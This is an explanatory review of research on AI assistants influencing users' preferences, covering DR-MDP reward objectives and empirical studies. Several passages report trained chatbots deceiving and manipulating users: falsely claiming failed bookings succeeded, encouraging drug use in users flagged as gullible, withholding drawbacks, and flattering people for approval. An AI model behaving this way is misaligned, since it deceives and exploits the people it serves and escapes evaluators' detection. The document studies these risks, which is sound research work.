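### Putting preferences into the state

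An engineer might object that none of this needs a new kind of model. An MDP's state can already include the contents of Alice's fridge, so it could also include her preferences, θ. The state would then be the pair (s, θ), and a single reward function could give different scores depending on θ.

On one of the two readings of this proposal that Carroll and colleagues consider, the assistant scores each step by the preferences the person has when the step begins. The mathematics doesn't force this choice, and it affects the result. When the assistant first shows Bob conspiracy theories, the step begins with his original self and ends with a conspiracy theorist. The step scores −100 by his preferences at the start and +100 by his preferences at the end. Always using the preferences at the start of each step would also leave out the original Bob's view of what happens after his conversion, when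 it might matter most.

On the other reading, the proposal doesn't specify which preference state to use when scoring each step. It then gives no more guidance on what to do than a DR-MDP does, and it lacks the DR-MDP's notation for comparing the options.

The engineer is right that an ordinary MDP can represent any answer once someone has chosen it. Carroll and colleagues prove this by including the whole history of events and preference states in the MDP's state, then setting the reward to zero until the end, when it equals the total the chosen rule assigns to that history. The construction works equally well for a rule that favors the original Bob and one that favors the conspiracy theorist, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

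### Three ways to add up the rewards

Let the assistant act for n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Three simple objectives differ only in whose evaluation they use. Each tells the assistant to maximise the expected value of a sum over all the steps:

| Objective | What the assistant adds up | Training that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time |
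| Final reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ) | Chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished responses |
| Initial reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | Systems that learn a person's reward function once and then maximise it |

The resemblances are loose, because the developers of these methods mostly did not consider that preferences might change. To make the comparison exact, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can work out a person's preference state from what it observes, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers enough cases. In practice, reward learning probably blends the opinions of many people in many moods into one fixed reward function that nobody chose deliberately. A system that maximises this function can still earn reward by influencing what people want.

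Small details of a product can change which objective it resembles. If users rate each of a chatbot's replies as they receive it, and developers train the chatbot to maximise the total rating over a conversation, the result resembles real-time reward. If users rate only the whole conversation after it ends, the result resembles final reward.

### Real-time reward

Real-time reward evaluates each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. A click reflects what someone wants when she clicks, so a system trained to maximise total clicks roughly follows this objective. The objective has some appeal because the person who has those preferences is the one who experiences that moment.

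For Bob, the totals are:

| Number of steps | Never showing conspiracy theories | Always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 |

With one or two steps, the assistant scores highest by leaving Bob alone. With three or more, it scores highest by converting him immediately and keeping him converted. It loses 100 points because the original Bob objects, but only once, since the converted Bob no longer has the preferences that made him object.

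The case for accepting this result assumes that 100 points for the conspiracy theorist are worth as much as 100 points for the original Bob. If they are, Bob does gain 100 at every later step, and perhaps his original self was wrong to be so opposed. Pettigrew faced the same problem of finding a common scale when averaging the utilities of different selves.

One could try to protect the original Bob by letting him report a larger loss. If he knows that the conspiracy theorist will gain 100 at each of nine later steps, he could rate the first step −1,000 instead of −100. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own figures, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

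They also describe a case in which real-time reward goes against what every self wants. To give it a story, suppose an assistant can flatter Alice, which puts her in an elated mood for the next step. In that mood she scores everything 20 points higher, but she dislikes the flattery in either mood:

| Alice's mood | Assistant does nothing | Assistant flatters her |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
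| Elated | 25 | 20 |

Over three steps, inaction gives a real-time reward of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while flattering Alice twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An assistant that maximises real-time reward would therefore choose flattery over inaction. But if the ordinary Alice scores all three steps, flattery gets 5 and inaction gets 15. If the elated Alice scores them, flattery gets 65 and inaction gets 75. Both would prefer that the assistant did nothing, so there is no normative ambiguity, but real-time reward still creates an incentive to influence her.

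A defender of real-time reward could say that Alice at least feels better. This is a serious reply if the 20 points measure happiness. But if they reflect only a tendency to give higher ratings when elated, the assistant has improved only the score. A system that receives only ratings can't distinguish between these cases.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Converting Bob produces a net gain after three steps because the loss occurs only once, while the gain keeps accumulating. In their Theorem 1, Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with finitely many states of the world and no randomness. The person has two possible preference states, and she leaves her original one only if the assistant takes a particular influencing action in a state it can reach. Once she leaves, she can't return.

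To state the theorem, let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose that after influencing her the assistant could achieve an average of r̄(influenced), and that without ever influencing her the best it could achieve is r̄(original). If

r̄(influenced) − r̄(original) > ε

for some positive number ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

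The proof compares policies that never influence her with one that influences her as soon as possible and then follows the better course.

1. Reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps, so whatever the assistant loses on the way is also fixed.
2. This loss doesn't affect the long-run average, because an ever longer run spreads it ever more thinly.
3. From then on, the influencing policy gains on the others by more than ε per step on average.
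4. Its lead eventually exceeds any fixed loss, so from some horizon onwards no policy without influence can be best.

For example, if an assistant loses 100 points by influencing someone and then gains an extra half a point per step, it recovers the loss after 200 further steps. That many steps would make a long conversation but would not be a long time on social media. A finite world without chance is convenient for the proof because any fixed way of behaving in it eventually repeats in a loop, so the averages always exist.

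Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because he recovers whenever the assistant stops, but the arithmetic is the same as if he never recovered. The assistant gains by converting him when −100 + 100(n − 1) exceeds 10n, which is when n is above about 2.2.

The theorem shows that the fourth premise of Russell's argument holds if the assistant looks far enough ahead, because a long enough horizon can make up for any fixed loss. It assumes the other empirical premises, namely that people have preference states that yield more reward, that an assistant can move them there, and that training will produce an assistant that does so. It doesn't establish whether the influence is good for people. A shorter horizon is the obvious remedy, but it removes only some of the incentives for influence.

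### Final reward

People often understand an experience better once it is over, which is a reason to have them judge the whole experience at the end. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, also relies on judgments made at the end. Annotators read pairs of finished responses and say which they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If a response changes an annotator's mind while she is reading it, she judges it by her new view.

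The original Bob's objection counts once under real-time reward but has no weight under final reward. If the assistant shows Bob conspiracy theories for a single step, the conspiracy theorist he has become scores that step at +100. If it leaves him alone, his original self scores the step at +10. So the assistant gets the most reward by converting him, even when it has only one step. Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as a "carte blanche" for influence.

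They suggest it may help to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot can earn a better verdict by giving a better response, but also by flattering the annotator, sounding more authoritative than it should, or hiding information. None of these requires the chatbot to plan beyond its current response. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) reports that training a model to earn users' thumbs-up occasionally led to manipulative behaviour.

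The comparison with RLHF depends on treating each word, or part of a word, as a separate step that can affect the reader. If the whole response counts as one step, RLHF looks more like an objective that considers only the next step. When an annotator gives feedback on someone else's conversation, the chatbot gains by changing the annotator's mind rather than the user's, which may leave the user better or worse off.

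### Initial reward

Russell himself proposes that the machine maximise the person's original reward function, which amounts to initial reward. This protects the original Bob because his evaluation applies to every step. Showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps therefore scores −1,000, while doing nothing scores +100.

But the protection applies to whatever preferences Bob has when the assistant learns them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he later recovered and wanted no more of them, the assistant would convert him back, because it would still be using his earlier preferences, by which his recovery is a loss. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not prevent it, because if the assistant has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy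 theories each time.

They give a more realistic example with a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what a client, Charlie, wants and train it to score well by those preferences over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would eventually have questioned them, whereas a good therapist would probably discourage them.

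Lock-in can also involve simply keeping someone away from an experience. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot making onion soup in a video game. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The player also gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers, so each soup brings her

3θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ

points of enjoyment. Handling onions makes her like it more. If she starts with θ at 0, caring only about plates, her first onion raises θ to 1/2 and her second to 3/4.

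A robot that maximises real-time reward might stand in front of the plates until she gives up and works with onions. She would come to like them, and her enjoyment would rise from 1 point per soup towards 3. This is a small example of Russell's argument, because a person who likes the more frequent task is easier to satisfy. A robot that maximises initial reward might stop her from ever trying onions. If she passed some on her way across the kitchen and decided to put one in a pot, this would help with the soup, but she might then want to do it more often and deliver fewer plates. The robot would block her because her initial self enjoys only plates.

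### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the preferences it is serving. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. He would hate being a poet and would carry on only with constant encouragement.

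In their version, Derek values each step as a poet at −10 once he is one. The other numbers here are invented. His ambitious self values each step as a poet at +10, and both selves value any other step at 0. The assistant acts for four steps, and its encouragement takes effect one step later, so he can be a poet for at most three of them. If it stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry by the next step and his ambition returns.

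| Assistant's policy | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him at every step | −30 | +30 | −30 |
| Encourage him at every step but the last | −30 | +30 | +30 |

To maximise Derek's initial reward, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though this replaces his ambition with an aversion. The aversion is a side effect of the only life that satisfies the ambition. So Russell was right that an assistant maximising the original reward function gains nothing from new preferences as such, but it may still change preferences while pursuing something else. Russell co-wrote the paper that makes this point.

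Under real-time reward, the assistant should leave Derek alone, which is the gentlest advice here. The strangest advice comes from using final reward, under which the assistant should push him through three steps that he hates and stop just before the end. Derek then drops poetry, recovers his ambition, and looks back with approval on having been a poet.

It is debatable whether optimising initial reward wrongs Derek, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Many people would say the same about a demanding vocation. But the model sets no limit on how much he could suffer. Even if he came to value life as a poet at −1,000 per step, initial reward would still favour it, because only his ambitious self's evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for a goal he no longer has.

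Another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, concerns drinking water rather than ambition. A man wants to drink two units a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. The only way to get him to drink two is to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self would then be fully satisfied and rate each day 0, up from −1, but the man himself, now worried and still missing his target, would rate each day −5.

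### Present bias without influence

Alice also evaluates her exercise session differently at different times, so one might expect a DR-MDP to describe her too. Carroll and colleagues discuss Strotz's work but see it as explaining apparent preference changes by unusual discounting, with the underlying preferences fixed. They do not model a present-biased person as a DR-MDP, so the following construction is not theirs, although it uses only their definitions.

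Let Alice's preference state be the day on which she is judging. It moves from Wednesday to Thursday to Friday whatever the assistant does. In each state, she discounts as in the exercise example, with a β of 1/2, and gives no weight to days that have passed. If the effort comes on Thursday and the health benefit on Friday, her evaluations are:

| Day on which she judges | Thursday's effort | Friday's benefit | The session |
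|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Thursday | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Friday | 0 | +8 | +8 |

Because θ follows the calendar, it changes in the same way under every policy. Carroll and colleagues call such a case uninfluenceable, and no objective can create an influence incentive in it. But it is still normatively ambiguous, since on Thursday Alice thinks it best to skip the session and on the other two days she thinks it best to go. The earlier case, in which Alice was flattered, had an influence incentive but no ambiguity. Time inconsistency and influence are therefore separate problems, and solving one needn't solve the other.

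Now suppose the assistant can decide whether she goes. By initial reward, it should send her if it starts on Wednesday and let her off if it starts on Thursday. By final reward, with Friday's Alice as the judge, it should send her. Real-time reward scores Thursday's effort as she does on Thursday and Friday's benefit as she does on Friday, which gives

−6 + 8 = +2.

The long-run standard gives the same answer, because each day is the present when it arrives. β therefore never reduces a day's weight, and adding up the days as Alice lives them has the same effect as setting β to 1. If δ were below 1, the two answers would differ slightly, since the long-run standard keeps that part of her discounting. So real-time reward, which led the assistant to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, handles present bias the way many economists think it should be handled. It fails with Bob because the assistant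 can move him into a state that gives higher scores, whereas nobody can move Alice to Friday early.

An assistant could still get the decision it wants by choosing whether to ask her for a binding answer on Wednesday or Thursday. Her preference states change on the same schedule either way, so by the model's definition the assistant has not influenced her.

The timetable is also a simplification. If Alice is impatient only when she sees something tempting, and the assistant can show her a burger advertisement on Thursday evening, then her preference state depends partly on what the assistant does, which makes her influenceable. Whether the assistant gains by tempting her depends on how its developers chose to add up her rewards.

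## What has been measured about AI systems changing what people want

The argument that an assistant gains by making people easier to satisfy rests on several empirical premises. Researchers have tested some of these premises but have measured quite different things. In a DR-MDP, an assistant influences Alice if it changes her preference state at all, whether the change is a passing mood, a new belief or a new ambition. An experimenter has to choose something more specific to measure.

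### Four outcomes

Suppose Alice used to cook on weekday evenings but, after a few months with an assistant, orders takeaways instead. At least four things could have changed:

| What changed | What this means for Alice | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | She orders takeaways | Record what she does |
| Beliefs | She now thinks takeaways are as healthy as her cooking | Ask her about the facts before and after |
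| Wanting | She feels a stronger pull towards takeaways, whether or not she enjoys them | Track how much she seeks them out, separately from how much she likes them |
| Values on reflection | When she thinks it over calmly and with the facts in front of her, she cares less about her health | Ask her away from the assistant, and again months later |

Her behaviour alone could change, for instance because the assistant makes ordering easier than cooking. If she has acquired a false belief, she should return to cooking once she has accurate information. If she has developed a craving, she may wish she didn't have it. Her long-run self wants something different only in the last case.

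Some common measures could belong in more than one row. A person who comes to agree more strongly with a government policy may have learned something about its effects or changed her mind about which effects matter.

### Training on simulated approval

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether training leads AI systems to influence people. By 2022, Carroll and others had simulated recommender systems with an incentive to influence users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots for such influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B, a small language model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave it a thumbs up or down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

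Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users were tempted by drugs, violence or theft and approved of answers that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such answers. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, and they disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users who asked political questions got strong agreement, however extreme their views.

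The fourth group was undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The simulation gave these users a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. Still, it is the clearest case of influence in the experiment, because the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what users did, whereas in the political conversations it only had to agree with what they already thought.

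Most people would presumably not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first set of conversations with only 2 per cent of users responding with thanks. Background notes included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the 2 per cent to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify the susceptible users when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

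Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to detect. After this training, the chatbot scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.
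- They had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and talked users out of booking instead.

Carroll and colleagues' theorem implies that the incentive to influence people should grow as the assistant looks further ahead. Williams and colleagues tested horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two, which they attributed to unstable training. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the theorem.

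The models in this experiment are now several generations old. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same behaviour, but the largest of these has 27 billion parameters, which is also small by current standards. There is more uncertainty about the users. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead the people judging them on factual and coding questions. More recent studies have examined what real users approve of and what happens to them.

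### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The team used a language model to screen the conversations for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values.

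In most of the flagged conversations, the researchers could see only a potential for harm. For instance, a user might repeatedly ask whether her partner is manipulative and accept the assistant's answer each time, but researchers can't tell from the transcript what she would have concluded by herself. The most common severe potential was for false beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

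Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude wrote for her. To see how people rate such conversations, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Harm that had happened | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | Approval in the rated sample |
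|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements not her own | None found | Well below average |
| Actions against her values | 0.018% | Well below average |

Users in the first row had typically come to believe in a conspiracy or persecution, and Claude had agreed with them. Some ended relationships or confronted people as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users in the last row had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and regretted it. Their behaviour had changed, but their regret suggests that their values had not.

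This also makes the middle row hard to interpret. The method detects harm mainly when the person recognises it during the conversation. If an assistant had thoroughly changed someone's values, she would be satisfied with the result, as Alice was with her fast food, and the transcript would contain no complaint. Finding no such cases among 1.5 million conversations is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

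When Sharma and colleagues counted every interaction with moderate or severe potential for harm, whether or not harm had visibly followed, approval was above average for all three kinds. This makes the simulated users of 2024 look less far-fetched. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The share of rated interactions with such potential for harm also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in an AI caused the rise.

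High ratings matter most if developers train on them, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which serves as the reward model in RLHF. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then used the preference model to select the best one. The selected answers were harmful about as often as answers picked at random. Unlike users' raw ratings, this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not favour the harmful answers, but it did not make them less frequent either.

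*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants considered conflicts with other people and received either sycophantic or more critical responses from an AI. The sycophantic responses raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 2.1 points and lowered their ratings of how likely they were to repair the relationship by 1.4 points. Participants also rated these responses 0.6 points higher for quality, and their own likelihood of using the AI again 0.8 points higher. In a further analysis of discussions about such conflicts, the first two effects were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.5 points, and adjusting for the type of conflict barely changed them.

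These results cover participants' beliefs about who was right and their stated intentions, not what they later did or whether they came to care less about the other person. They show that the same answers can shift a person's judgement and earn a better rating from that person, so training on such ratings would reward those answers.

### Persuasion within one conversation

Flattery mostly strengthens what people already think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could instead move people to a position it had been told to argue for. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

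Talking to the AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Talking to ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four former world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

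The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also had a slightly larger advantage with participants who knew less about the issue. This suggests that it worked mainly by changing people's beliefs about the policies, perhaps without changing their values much.

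In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as 18 professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is a stronger result than a change in a rating, because donating cost people money. Still, someone who donates after learning what the charity does may be acting on values she already held.

An AI can also change people's beliefs without their knowing its purpose. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics as they occurred and explained what the model might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the hidden objective than those of participants without the interface. In a pilot, participants often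 spotted the manipulation themselves, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the AI what to aim for. The results are good evidence that an AI can change beliefs and behaviour in a short conversation, but they don't show whether a system trained only to satisfy people would do so. The measured effects were also immediate, and beliefs formed in a quarter of an hour may not last.

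### Wanting more and liking less

The best evidence on longer exposure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the same language model with more or less relationship-seeking behavior. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

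The researchers adjusted the model with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more likely to talk about itself and claim to have feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. This let the researchers vary this one trait in small steps without relying on written instructions that a participant might override.

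They also separated liking (how pleasant or engaging people find an experience) from wanting (how strongly people seek to repeat it). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

| Outcome, on scales of 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | +11 |
| Engagingness, twentieth session | +4 |
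| Sadness when the conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Over the month, participants became less engaged by the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the conversations ending increased in every group, and faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly be a response to losing access soon. But losing access is a weaker explanation for the higher intention to seek companionship, which did not appear in people who had talked to a warm version only once.

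For 23 per cent of participants, wanting went up while liking went down. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. If people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, the estimate was one more in every 11. The first estimate is barely statistically significant on a one-sided test, so the effect could be much smaller.

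The increase in wanting did not come with a lasting benefit. The warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, they had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Developers often collect ratings from single conversations. Comparing these models that way would show an 11-point advantage that was mostly gone after 20 sessions, so training on people's first reactions would favour the wrong version. People liked moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them, while the warmest versions put people off. When Kirk and colleagues measured 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the newer ones tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model was somewhat below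 the level of warmth at which people became most attached.

To test long-term personalisation, the researchers randomly chose whether each participant's model could draw on earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with this access and 33 without it. The access had no effect on how much they liked the model or how helpful they found it, but it made them see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points.

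Unlike the persuasion experiments, this trial shows repeated use of an AI changing what people want, though the change is in their desire for the AI itself. Someone who wants more AI companionship than she did a month ago may still hold the same views about friendship and how she ought to spend her evenings, and may even regret the time she spends with the AI.

### Whether assistants notice a change

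People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to AI. An assistant that misses such a change will keep serving the earlier preference. This resembles the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, except that here nobody chose to make the earlier preference permanent.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can track changes in a user's preferences, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. In one example, a woman who likes to discuss problems through philosophical questions becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the change in her preference. Later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model must choose the answer that suits her now from five options, one of which fits her old preference. All the preference changes in the benchmark come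 from life events like this, so it doesn't measure influence by the assistant.

The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. The wrong answers the models chose are more informative. A model with no tendency to rely on old preferences would pick the outdated option in a quarter of its errors. The models picked it in 29 per cent on average, and every model was above a quarter. They were also less accurate when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, so most of their difficulty had other causes.

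Newer models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested two of them on 200 of the questions, giving them only the relevant conversations to read. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58 per cent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. The models evidently struggled to work out what the event implied, although this was usually possible. A majority of three human annotators identified the intended new preference in 87 per cent of the cases they checked.

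An assistant could learn that someone's preferences have changed by making a mistake and being corrected. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, 2026) prove that this is sometimes the only way. If an assistant is confident that someone still likes Coke, it has no reason to ask before fetching one. Its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of requests unless it gets feedback afterwards, in which case it needs to make only about one mistake per change.

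The proof assumes that a correction reveals what the person prefers now. If Alice's assistant reminds her about the gym and she tells it to stop, the assistant might record a lasting change of preference when she is only present-biased. And if an assistant has influenced someone, her feedback will reflect the preferences it gave her, so a system that tracks her preferences perfectly could still have changed them.

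### Lasting change of values

None of the studies reviewed here shows that an assistant's optimisation has caused a lasting change in anyone's values. The experiment in which training produced the influence used simulated users. In the experiments with real people, the researchers set the AI's behaviour by giving it a position to argue, a hidden objective or a set level of warmth. Claude's behaviour in Sharma and colleagues' data did come from a developer's training, but that study had no comparison group and analysed each conversation separately.

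To close this gap, researchers could randomly assign people either an assistant trained on user approval or the same assistant without that training. They would ask people about their values beforehand, take the assistant away after some months, and ask again much later. Such a trial would be expensive and, if the researchers expected harm, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics as reasons for not using real users.

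A trial would also have to be large, because people's preferences change even without an assistant's influence. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six relevant preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, although some of this may be noise in the ratings. If an assistant raised that share to 20 per cent, a trial would need about 3,800 events in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, even if every event were independent.

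The lack of evidence is therefore not very reassuring, particularly as the longest controlled trial lasted a month. It also does less to support the guarantees of benefit than it might seem to, because they assume that the assistant can't change the person's reward function. In a DR-MDP, that function depends on her beliefs and moods as well as her values. An assistant can change some of those beliefs in a fourteen-minute conversation, and within a month it can change how much she wants to come back to it.

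## Objectives designed to remove the incentive to influence

Real-time, final and initial reward can each give an assistant an incentive to change what Alice wants. Researchers have proposed several other objectives to remove this incentive, but each either goes wrong in some simple example or leaves the assistant with almost nothing to do.

### Short horizons

Under real-time reward, an assistant converts Bob to conspiracy theories if it looks at least three steps ahead, so an obvious remedy is to make it look less far. With myopic reward, the assistant picks the action with the highest expected value of

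R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

at each step and ignores everything that comes later. The original Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at +10, so the assistant leaves him alone.

Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon has three effects. The system can't learn strategies that take longer than the horizon to carry out, such as slowly building up a habit. It also has less time to make up for the initial loss from influencing someone, which protects Bob. But a short horizon also hides any harm that appears later.

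Their example of hidden harm is clickbait. Suppose a feed shows a user either news or clickbait each day, with these invented rewards:

| User's state | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

A day of clickbait leaves the user disillusioned the next day, and a day of news restores her trust. A feed that maximizes only today's score shows clickbait whenever she is trusting and news whenever she isn't. Over ten days it scores 45, while news every day would have scored 50. A feed that always plans at least two days ahead sticks to news, because clickbait gains 3 today but loses at least 4 tomorrow. In this example, the shortest horizon is the harmful one. YouTube tried longer horizons partly because of clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the change worked. They also note that a longer horizon could let a recommender learn to encourage addictive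 use, which it could not learn by optimizing one step at a time.

There may also be no single cut-off between safe and unsafe horizons. In another of their examples, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then a reward that starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step. Leaving her alone gives a reward of 1 per step.

| Horizon | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
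|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The assistant has an incentive to influence the person at every horizon from 6 to 15 and at no others. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no such incentive and might wrongly assume that there was none at 10.

### Systems that look further ahead than they seem to

Developers can also be wrong about how far ahead their system looks. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last if she watches it, as YouTube's did in 2016. It makes one choice at a time, but the length of the session depends on what it shows her afterwards. Its training repeats a cycle:

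1. The recommender shows the videos with the longest predicted sessions.
2. The developers record how long the sessions last.
3. They retrain the predictor on these records, and the recommender starts using the new predictions.

In each cycle, the predictor learns how good a video is given the recommender's later choices, and the recommender then improves on those choices. This is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender reaches the best policy for the whole session, as if its developers had trained it to plan ahead. Real predictions are less accurate, and platforms filter and reorder the results, so it is unclear how close real systems come to that policy.

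*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) identifies a related problem with meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts how a system learns. A feed can change its users' interests or drive some users away, which changes the data it receives next. A system rewarded only for its next prediction has no incentive to exploit this. But if the outer process favours systems that do well over time, it can favour those whose earlier choices left them with users who are easier to predict. In a simulated recommender, strong meta-learners improved their results this way. In simple tests for the behaviour, meta-learning and Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, both sometimes failed but passed once the researchers added a countermeasure.

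Short horizons haven't prevented harmful influence in language models either. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users even with horizons of one or two steps.

### The preferences a person would have had anyway

Another approach is to keep the long horizon but change whose preferences count. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the assistant had done nothing. Since these are uncertain, it weights each preference state by its probability under inaction:

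Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

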